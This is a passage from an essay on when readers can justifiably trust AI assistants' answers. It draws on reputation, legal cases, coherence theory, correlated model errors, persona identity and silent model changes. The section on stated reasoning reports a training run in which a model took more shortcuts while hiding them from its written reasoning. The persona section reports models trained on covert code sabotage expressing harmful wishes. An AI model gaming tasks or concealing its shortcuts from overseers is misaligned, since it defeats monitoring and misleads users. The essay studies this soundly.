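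The same figures determine how large the dues must be. Suppose the company in the example can abandon its name after a lapse and start again, but a new name earns nothing for *k* periods before customers trust it. If customers notice the lapse, it costs the company 9(1 − 0.9*ᵏ*). This is about 4.7 when *k* is seven, too little to deter the lapse, and about 5.1 when *k* is eight, just enough to deter it.

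Friedman and Resnick also considered free pseudonyms that people cannot replace, and entry fees, which let people trust newcomers at once but keep out those who cannot afford to pay. A large AI company cannot easily abandon its name, but a small developer can put somebody else's model into an app, give it a reassuring medical name and launch another app when the first gets bad reviews. A user has reason to be more suspicious of that app than of a well-known assistant, even if the same model produces the answers.

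### What the law has made companies answer for

Besides the informal penalty of a damaged reputation, courts can impose formal penalties, as in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even after flying, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the refund within a week. The airline refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

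The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and negligently made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

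Rivers found Air Canada liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot gave Moffatt accurate information. Nobody at the company had meant to tell Moffatt anything false, and Rivers did not have to decide whether a chatbot can assert or testify. So the law can hold someone responsible for a statement even if philosophers are right that no one made it.

However, the decision covers a case that favours this view. An airline knows its own refund policy better than anyone else and can easily check what its chatbot says about it. A company whose assistant answers questions on every subject has no such advantage over a pharmacist when the question is about medicines. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, referring to terms in its tariff without giving the tribunal a copy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary on the case, the lawyer Sookman (2024) observes that the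 airline does not seem to have relied on its website's terms either, although such terms commonly disclaim responsibility for chatbot errors.

General-purpose assistants come with disclaimers of this kind. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have warned people not to treat output as their only source of factual information or as a substitute for professional advice. Such warnings helped the company win *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit that a Georgia court decided in 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise another lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what the journalist already knew. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had any damages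 he could recover.

The two decisions are consistent, because both depended partly on what the reader of the answer could reasonably believe. But the defence that succeeded in Georgia is awkward for anyone who hopes to rely on institutional backing, because a company can hardly vouch for an answer while arguing that sensible readers would not take it as fact.

### What companies publish about their models

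AI companies make some public commitments about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both call for honesty, and critics can hold the companies to that standard. If an assistant regularly invented references, its maker could not claim never to have aimed at truthfulness. But these documents describe the companies' aims, and a model can fall short of them.

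System cards, which companies publish when they release a model, contain evidence about its reliability. In April 2025, OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini reported that they gave false information in 33% and 48% of their answers, respectively, to a set of questions about public figures. Hume would have thought this admission more credible because it was against the company's interest. It is also much more useful than a general warning that the assistant can make mistakes, because readers learn which questions to be careful with. But the company still chooses the tests and writes the report, so a card that omits medicines gives the woman no evidence to rely on.

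Regulators can penalise companies that mislead the public about their products. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from a company and act against unfair or deceptive practices. These powers are better suited to dealing with a company's claims about its assistant than with the assistant's answers to users' questions, such as questions about ibuprofen.

Marchal and colleagues propose a more elaborate system of institutional support. Human experts, they observe, owe part of their credibility to peer review and penalties for dishonesty, and they want equivalents for AI. One is a verifiable credential, a secure digital marker that could show who owns or developed a system, which model version it runs and what it was mainly trained on. Another is a signed record of who produced a piece of content, with what technology and on whose authority. When one AI system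 consulted another, both would log the exchange in a standard form, and the second would list its sources and how it had weighted them. If two trustworthy systems disagreed, a third could examine the logs and decide between them.

These measures would restore some of the benefits a stable identity gives a hearer. A credential that named the version would let the woman match her assistant's answer to the test results for that version, which a brand name does not. The credential would not show that the answer was true, because a company can sign a false statement as securely as a true one. Marchal and colleagues also warn that records of who wrote what could expose people to surveillance.

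They also propose that the public help decide how much error is acceptable before anyone lets a system act on its own in fields such as medicine and law, and that people have ways to get false outputs retracted. Newspapers print corrections for all their readers, but an assistant's mistake may appear in a single private conversation. A company that stored its conversations could send a correction to everyone who had received the same wrong advice about warfarin, which a newspaper cannot do for everyone who read an article. But the company would have to search medical questions to find those users, and many people might object.

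### Backing a product and backing an answer

Even with all this in place, the company would be vouching for a product in general and not for any particular answer. It has never considered her question, whereas the pharmacist considered this customer and these two drugs before he gave his warning.

That difference matters less for justification than it may seem. A thermometer maker has not checked the reading on a particular child's thermometer either, but if it guarantees that readings will be within a tenth of a degree, a parent who trusts the guarantee has good grounds for believing the reading. General backing supports a particular belief when it is specific about that kind of case and the company loses something if the backing turns out to be wrong. An AI company could offer such backing by publishing its assistant's error rate on questions about drug interactions and compensating people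 harmed by wrong answers. A statement that the assistant is helpful but can make mistakes gives a user much less reason to believe a particular answer, because it would be true of almost any assistant.

A company can be harder to hold accountable for an assistant's error than for a thermometer's. If a thermometer is off by two degrees, the maker has plainly broken its guarantee. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, one wrong answer in twenty is what the company led people to expect, and the person who receives it may have no complaint. By contrast, a pharmacist who gives one customer dangerous advice cannot excuse himself by saying that he advised nineteen others correctly.

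The company's own interests are a separate problem. They give users a reason to doubt an assistant's answers about its maker's safety record or a competitor's products, but that reason does not apply to a question about ibuprofen. Newspapers and pharmacies have conflicts of interest too, but their readers and customers have had a long time to learn what those conflicts are. Companies also want users to come back, which may lead them to reward agreeable answers on any subject.

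The legal penalties meant to keep a company honest can also distort its answers. A company is more likely to face a lawsuit if its assistant misses a dangerous combination of drugs than if it warns against a harmless one. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs of drugs are dangerous, and a cautious assistant warns against all 20 but also 40 of the 80 safe pairs. Only 20 of its 60 warnings are correct, while all 40 pairs it calls safe are safe. A user who knew this would have more reason to believe the assistant when it called a pair safe than when it called one dangerous. An unnecessary warning about ibuprofen would do the woman with the headache little harm, but a patient could become seriously ill if such a warning led her to stop taking a drug she needed.

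## The view that agreement and coherence can support belief

Suppose a pharmacist, a leaflet and an AI assistant all warn a woman with a headache not to take ibuprofen with warfarin. Three sources give her more reason to believe the warning than one would, and she can see that they agree without knowing who wrote the leaflet or what produced the assistant's answer.

Coherence theorists make the more general claim that a belief is justified by how it fits with a person's other beliefs, and that no belief has to serve as a foundation for the rest. The obvious objection is that a perfectly coherent story can still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* adds that any coherent set of beliefs could be contradicted by another that is equally coherent. Most leading coherentists therefore give a special role to beliefs that are close to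 experience.

The woman could use coherence to check her assistant's answer by looking for contradictions within it, asking the same assistant again, asking an assistant from another company, or comparing the answer with what she already knows about her medicine. These checks catch different errors, and some are much better than others.

### Witnesses who tell the same story

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". None of them deserves much trust alone. But a false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, so several false witnesses would be very unlikely to tell the same one. Lewis compared such agreement to drawing one marble at a time from a huge collection and getting the only white one every time.

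Suppose a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely beforehand, and a source gives the right one 60% of the time. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the other nine, so each wrong answer has a probability of 0.4/9, or about 0.044. After one report, the probability that the answer is right is 0.60. Now a second source, just as accurate, gives the same answer. Either both are right, which has a probability of 0.6² = 0.36, or both have hit on the same wrong answer, which has a probability of 9 × (0.4/9)², or about 0.018. The probability that they are right is therefore

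0.36/(0.36 + 0.018) ≈ 0.95.

This calculation assumes that the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the truth, an error by one source doesn't make an error by the other more likely. If the second source merely repeats the first, it will agree whether the first is right or wrong, so the probability stays at 0.60. If it copies half the time and otherwise answers independently, the probability is about 0.70.

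The table gives the probability that an answer is right when different numbers of independent sources agree on it.

| Agreeing reports | Each source right 10% of the time | Each right 20% of the time | Each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.87 | over 0.999 |

Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when there are fewer possible wrong answers. If a question has only two possible answers, two independent sources that are each right 60% of the time and agree on an answer raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin is a yes-or-no question, so two sources that independently say "no" support each other less than two that independently give the same dose of a drug.

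Laurence BonJour agreed with Lewis about the witnesses, but in 1985 he argued that they needed no credibility of their own as long as they were independent. The difficulty, shown in the 10% column, is that a source that picks at random among ten answers is right 10% of the time, and the probability never rises however many such sources agree. Erik Olsson proved this generally in 2002, following an earlier argument by Michael Huemer. If a report by itself leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, the witness is just as likely to make it when the claim is false as when it is true. When witnesses are conditionally independent, the probability that they agree is the product of their separate probabilities, so their agreement is also just as likely either way and is not evidence for the claim.

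Some philosophers still defend BonJour. Huemer later decided that his own argument had defined independence and lack of credibility wrongly. William Roche takes BonJour to mean only that each report alone gives the claim a probability of 0.5. With ten possible answers, two such independent witnesses would together raise that probability to 0.90, but each witness would already be much more reliable than a guesser.

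AI assistants easily meet Lewis's condition, since they answer most questions far better than someone choosing at random. Their independence is much more doubtful.

### Why no measure of coherence guarantees truth

If agreement is evidence, a more coherent set of reports might always be more likely to be true. To test this, philosophers first needed a measure of coherence. Glass and Olsson proposed dividing the probability that two claims are both true by the probability that at least one is, which gives the maximum value of 1 whenever two witnesses say the same thing. Tomoji Shogenji divided the probability that both are true by the product of their separate probabilities, which gives higher scores to agreement on more specific claims. Two sources that choose the same one of ten equally likely answers score 0.1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 10, while two that choose the same one of two score 2.

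Both measures depend only on the content of the reports, so a copied report scores as well as an independent one, even though only the independent one is further evidence. To test coherence fairly, one has to assume that the reports are independent, that each has some credibility, and that other things stay equal when coherence varies. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that even under these assumptions, no measure of this kind guarantees that the more coherent set is at least as likely to be true. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005.

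Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses two sets of three claims whose order of probability depends on how reliable the witnesses are. A small example shows how this can happen. Three witnesses each report one claim. In one case, there is beforehand a 10% chance that all three claims are true and a 90% chance that exactly one is. In another, there is a 10% chance that all three are true, a 20% chance that exactly two are and a 70% chance that none is. Suppose a witness is a tenth as likely to report a claim when it is false as when it is true. After the reports, the probability that all three claims are true is

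0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.92

in the first case and

0.1/(0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1³) ≈ 0.83

in the second. If the witnesses are less reliable, and half as likely to report a false claim as a true one, the figures are 0.31 and 0.35, so the order has reversed. A measure that looks only at the claims has to rank the two sets the same way both times, and so it must be wrong at least once.

Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. Nobody knows at the outset whether they are reliable, but their agreement is evidence that they are. Olsson holds the initial trust in them fixed and varies the claim's prior probability. Agreement on a less probable claim is stronger evidence that the witnesses are reliable, but the claim also starts from a lower probability. Which effect is larger depends on the initial trust in the witnesses.

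Some philosophers accept these results but think coherence is still a useful guide. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one for almost all the established measures of coherence. Other philosophers question the assumptions behind the results. Huemer objects to the standard definition of independence and to the idea that coherence depends only on content. Several critics would hold more factors equal when comparing two sets, but this risks making coherence a guide to truth merely by definition.

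None of this affects the calculation for two agreeing sources, because it depends on how accurate the sources are, how their errors are related and how many answers are possible, not on a degree of coherence. Someone who wants to know how strongly an agreement supports a belief has to estimate those three things, and an impression that the reports fit together well is a poor substitute.

### Coherence within a single answer

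Goldberg's reader of an unattributed website can check whether the site's parts fit together. But in a model's answer, each word depends on the words before it, so the sentences are not separate reports. An answer that begins by calling the two drugs safe together will probably go on to explain why they are safe.

A good explanation can make an answer more coherent without adding evidence. Suppose Jane reports that Tweety is a bird and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. The two claims fit together poorly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used a similar example to argue that coherence does not lead to truth, since the larger set of claims is more coherent but contains one more claim that could be false. Bovens and Olsson replied that the extra report is itself evidence, and that it can make the larger set more probable than the smaller set was without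 it. Their reply depends on the extra report. If one assistant makes all three claims in a single answer, the penguin claim makes the other two fit together but adds no report from another witness.

Contradictions are more informative. If a speaker calls the drugs safe in one paragraph of an answer and dangerous in the next, the answer contains a mistake, and the reader can tell without knowing any medicine.

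### Asking the same model again

Researchers have developed several ways to look for contradictions across repeated answers. In self-consistency sampling, which Wang and colleagues introduced to improve accuracy, a model answers the same question many times with some randomness in its word choice, and a program takes the most common answer. SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul and colleagues (2023), looks for invented facts by checking each sentence of an answer against other answers to the same prompt, on the theory that a model that makes up a date will probably make up a different one next time.

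Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Farquhar and others developed, measures how widely the answers vary in meaning. A program groups answers that mean the same thing, however they are worded, and calculates

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. If ten answers all warn of bleeding in different words, *H* is 0. If five call the drugs safe and five call them dangerous, *H* is 1. If the ten answers give five different doses, two answers for each, *H* is about 2.3.

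All these methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how reliable that sign is. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course asked three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family hard questions, 50 times each, and collected 265,000 answers. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and others from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.

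Answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right, but the link was weak to moderate. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. It was higher on AIME than on GPQA in every comparison. This fits the witness calculation, because AIME has a thousand possible answers, so a model is less likely to repeat a wrong one by chance.

A model can be very consistent about things it gets wrong. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three models on GPQA but slightly less accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. When at least 80% of its answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, it answered wrongly every time. The model dates from April 2025 and a few questions may have faulty answer keys, so 48% is not a reliable estimate of a current assistant's error rate.

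Changing a question can expose errors that repeating it misses. When Ding shuffled the order of the answer options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content as before on only 35% of them, so some of its apparent confidence came from a preference for certain letters.

Asking a question repeatedly can expose errors that vary from one sample to the next, such as invented page numbers and guesses about obscure facts, but not errors the model makes every time, including common misconceptions and facts that changed after training. If the woman's assistant learned an outdated rule about warfarin, she could ask it fifty times and get the same rule. A familiar manner doesn't help either, because a model can keep its persona while changing its answer.

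She could also challenge the answer. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) examines why some answers withstand challenges better than others. A model may support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its claim about Oslo more fragile. The researchers trained a probe, a classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to estimate how strongly the model supports a claim. They applied it to the claim alone and in sentences that first suppose another claim. They defined the claim's stability as the share of other claims, among those the model does not reject, that, when supposed, leave support for the original claim above the threshold for belief.

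Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities but only 0.71 for medical claims about what drugs treat. The researchers then repeatedly challenged the models in conversation. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable claims shifted more on average than stable ones that the model had at first supported just as strongly. An assistant's answers about medicines may therefore change more easily than its answers about geography, even when it seems equally sure of both. But a stable claim can be false, and some models abandoned accurate answers about the climate. If the woman's assistant changes its answer only because she objects, she should check another source before believing either answer.

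### Asking a different model

An assistant from another company may make many of the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

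Overlap of this kind makes agreement much weaker evidence. In the ten-answer example, two sources are each right 60% of the time. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16 × 0.6), or about 0.79, instead of 0.95. If they also go wrong on exactly the same questions, the probability falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.71.

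In some subjects, models share even more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the right answer.

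Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent voters a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families looked at 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. If *k* voters have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth

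*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent voters. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. The same measure gave about 5.8 for human annotators.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Even so, 90.9% is well above the best model's 71.8% accuracy over all the questions, so unanimity was evidence that an answer was right.

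Comparing models two at a time can hide how often they all fail together. If three models are each wrong half the time and any two look independent, all three could still be wrong on a quarter of the questions instead of the expected eighth. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that the correlations between pairs do not determine the rate of total failure, and measured that rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems in a mathematics test, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs would suggest. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

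Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that pairing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted the same false claim. They tested 15 models with public weights. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs in the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly.

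A formula explains why. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15% lowers that share to 6.8%. A second assistant's accuracy therefore matters more than who made it, although the gain from accuracy may be smaller in practice because accurate models tend to make the same errors.

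Gorbett and colleagues also used a check that doesn't require an answer key. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. But if both accept only the false claim, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data.

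The woman could try something similar by asking in one conversation whether the two drugs are safe together and in another whether they are dangerous together. If the answer is yes both times, at least one answer is wrong. One yes and one no would be consistent, but both answers could still be wrong.

### Fit with what the reader already knows

A reader's own knowledge is often the best second source available, because it usually comes from somewhere other than the assistant. In the ten-answer example, suppose the reader can already rule out eight of the answers and thinks the other two equally likely. If a source that is right 60% of the time gives one of those two, the probability that it is right is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4/9), or about 0.93, which is nearly as high as if a second independent source had given the same answer.

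The woman may already know things that support her assistant's warning. If her doctor told her to avoid aspirin while taking warfarin, and she knows that ibuprofen is a drug of the same type, she should expect to be warned against ibuprofen too. If the assistant had said ibuprofen was safe, that would conflict with what she knows, and she would have good reason to ask someone else.

But she has to consider where her knowledge came from. If she learned about aspirin from a chatbot last year, that answer and the new one may share an error. The assistant may also base its answer on what her question suggests, as ChatGPT did with Forum AI's prompts about voter identification laws. If she asks why ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and the assistant agrees, it may only be repeating her assumption.

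### Whether an assistant's stated reasoning adds support

Many assistants explain their answers, and some models write out a long chain of reasoning first. A reader can treat this text as an argument, whose steps matter, or as a report of how the model reached its answer.

As an argument, an assistant's explanation can add a good deal of support for a belief. If the assistant explains to a woman that warfarin slows clotting and that ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, she can look up each claim elsewhere. Her belief then rests partly on those sources. If she doesn't check, she has only a longer answer whose parts fit together.

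Writing out the steps can also help the model answer correctly. When Ding's participants told GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, its accuracy rose by about seven percentage points on both tests. Among GPQA questions on which at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 28% of the time with written reasoning and 39% without it. So a reader may have some reason to prefer an answer that follows written reasoning, even if she never reads the steps.

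Treating the reasoning as a report on the process is riskier. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that the written reasoning does not always show how the model reached its answer. Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, separate from any model Google released, in which the penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) also affected the model's written reasoning.

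During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the pressure caused the change.

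Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 20 of every 100 tasks and never mentions one that it didn't take. If 11.2% of the shortcuts go unmentioned, the reasoning looks clean in about 82.2 solutions, and about 2.2 of those (2.7%) involve a shortcut. If 36.4% go unmentioned, the share rises to about 8.3%. The reasoning would look better on average, but a reader would have less reason to trust any piece of it that looked clean.

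The woman should therefore give most weight to the parts of an explanation that she can check elsewhere, such as the claim that ibuprofen and aspirin are drugs of the same type. If the assistant adds that it compared several medical guidelines before answering, she should ask which ones and look at them. Otherwise her only evidence for the comparison comes from the same source as the answer she is trying to check.

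## Does the same speaker persist behind an AI product's name?

In March, the woman's assistant correctly told her not to take her antibiotic with milk. In June, under the same name and in the same friendly tone, it warns her about ibuprofen. If the same speaker gave both answers, the first is part of its track record, and she can hold it to both. Whether the same speaker gave both depends on what the speaker is, which philosophers dispute, and on how often companies change the systems behind their products, which researchers have begun to measure.

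### The candidates and their records

Chalmers argues that the user's conversational partner is the thread. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks the partner should process her words and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it seems to have, and form a single system. The model meets these criteria poorly because it does not change as a conversation goes on, and it can play a careful physician in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist in another. A thread does better, partly because it survives a change of model, but its record contains only the earlier replies in that conversation. On this view, the answer about milk came from a different speaker unless the woman is still typing in the conversation she began in March.

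The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any speaker lasts even that long. Each token comes from a separate pass through the model. In Birch's view, successive passes share only the transcript and the similarity of the weights, which is far less than the memories, beliefs and character that connect a person from one day to the next. He calls the impression of a lasting conversation partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion". If he is right, the speaker has no track record, and an answer that contradicts itself contains a mistake even though nobody has changed their mind.

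Beckmann and Butlin reply that the passes share much more than a transcript. As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that later passes can look up. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the calculation that follows the 101st token draws on 64,000 links of this kind to earlier positions. Some of them seem to carry plans that can't be found in the transcript. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a pattern of activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude had written the first word, and steered the line towards that ending.

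This reply also counts against the thread. A new model cannot use the old one's stored numbers, so it has to build its own from the transcript, and it might finish the same line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that changes models contains two successive minds, and that the virtual instance is a better candidate than the thread. Moving to another server running the same model matters much less, because the rebuilt numbers are almost identical. On this view, the woman's record can restart without her noticing. If a fast model tells her the drugs are safe, and a slower one answers her next question by calling them dangerous, then two different speakers have disagreed under the same product name.

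Other philosophers and researchers start from the character that users recognise. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, compare a language model to an author who can write many characters. In early training, the model learns to simulate all sorts of people and machines, and later training refines one character, the Assistant, with whom users mainly interact. This view explains why models trained to slip security flaws into code began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, since secret sabotage is evidence of a malicious character. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the prompts openly asked for insecure code, because doing what someone asked is not evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their view accounts for assistants' behaviour.

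If the character is the speaker, its record could in principle span several models that all present the same character. That record would be long but a poor guide to accuracy. A doctor in a television series can remain the same character when the writers change, but the quality of her medical advice depends on who is writing. A new model could likewise keep the old one's manner and values but give less accurate advice about warfarin.

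Beckmann and Butlin tie personas more closely to particular networks. They rely on a study that recorded the internal activity of three models as they played 275 characters. In one model, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the characters, although the activity had more than 4,000 dimensions. The most important direction ran from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to roles like ghost and demon. A long conversation about a model's own experience could push it away from the assistant end until it claimed to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin then altered the numbers that one model had stored during its earlier replies in such a conversation. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "language model" every time with the alteration and a "ghost in the machine" every time without it.

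Beckmann and Butlin take this evidence to support two further candidates. An instance-persona is the part of one conversation in which one model presents one persona. A model-persona is the set of mechanisms that produce one model's behaviour in any conversation where a given persona is active. It has no memories connecting its conversations, and it could believe one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another. Beckmann and Butlin do not choose between these two candidates and the virtual instance, and they say there is only partial evidence that personas occupy separate, stable regions.

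| Candidate speaker | Past statements that form its record |
|---|---|
| No lasting speaker | None |
| Instance-persona | One model's replies in this conversation, in one persona |
| Virtual instance | One model's replies in this conversation |
| Thread | All replies in this conversation |
| Model-persona | One model's replies in that persona, in every conversation |
| Model | One model's replies in every conversation |
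| Character shared by several models | Replies in that character from every model that presents it |

The model-persona comes closest to what testers measure, since they usually question one model in its normal assistant character. A change of persona could make their results misleading. Beckmann and Butlin cite a finding that the pattern that marks claims as true or false within a model can shift with its persona.

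But a user can rely on a test without settling this dispute, because a good record supports a prediction of accuracy whoever or whatever is speaking. For that prediction, she needs to know whether the process that produced the tested answers is still running. The dispute matters more when she wants to hold a speaker to an earlier statement, because then she needs to know whether whatever is answering her now made that statement.

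### Measuring changes behind a fixed name

Software developers reach a model through an endpoint, an online address that accepts prompts for a named model and returns its output. Providers usually present an endpoint as serving a consistent version. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months to check whether they stayed the same.

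Their method is very cheap. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the model's log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly even when nobody has changed anything, because a provider's computers process other people's requests at the same time and may use different hardware for each one. The researchers therefore compare averages over two neighbouring periods of 24 queries each. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later periods, and *n* different tokens appear, the size of the shift is

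*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|.

An *S* of 1 means that a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less probable. The researchers reported a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rates differed greatly between providers. Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, had nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, or 2.2 per year, and xAI had one in 2.8. OpenAI had none in 6.9. This is good evidence that OpenAI's endpoints changed less often than Fireworks's, but it does not show that they never change. If their true rate were 0.43 per year, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years.

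All but three of the changes affected models whose weights are public. Anyone can download such a model and keep a fixed copy, but a customer who pays a company to run it relies on that company not to change it. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

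The figure of 0.86 could be too high or too low for a user's purposes. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and some of the changes may have made no difference to accuracy. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the system splits up text. But the strict threshold excludes small changes, although the same statistic could detect a single step of extra training in laboratory tests on altered copies of small models. A test of the first token can also miss changes that affect only the later part of an answer.

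The study also covers only endpoints that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, 23% of reachable endpoints did. The study does not cover consumer apps like the one on the woman's phone, which have more parts that can change, including web search, memory, the software that chooses between models, and the system prompt (hidden instructions the company places before the user's words). Companies also move apps to new models on purpose, while developers often pay for an endpoint because they want it to stay the same. The rate for apps may therefore be considerably higher.

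Some changes to an assistant surprise even the company that runs it. Chauvin and colleagues cite xAI's accounts of three incidents in 2025 in which its assistant Grok answered users on the social network X under a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. A new prompt can change an assistant's answers without any change to its weights, so users could not have learned of these changes from a label naming the model version.

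### When a reseller supplies the model

Users who go through a reseller may also get a different model from the one advertised. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not offer it. They found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and they tested 24 endpoints at three of the services.

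The researchers identified each model with a fingerprint test, which sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed. At two services, for instance, answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of a small open model. The test was right 96% of the time on six endpoints whose models the researchers knew, so its errors are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

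A service's accuracy does not reliably show whether it is running the model it names. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly through Google's official service but only about 37% through the three resellers, even though the fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The researchers could not establish why accuracy fell. At one service, the fingerprint suggested that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, had replaced GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B by itself, it scored 42.93% on the GPQA science test, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%, though it did much worse at competition mathematics.

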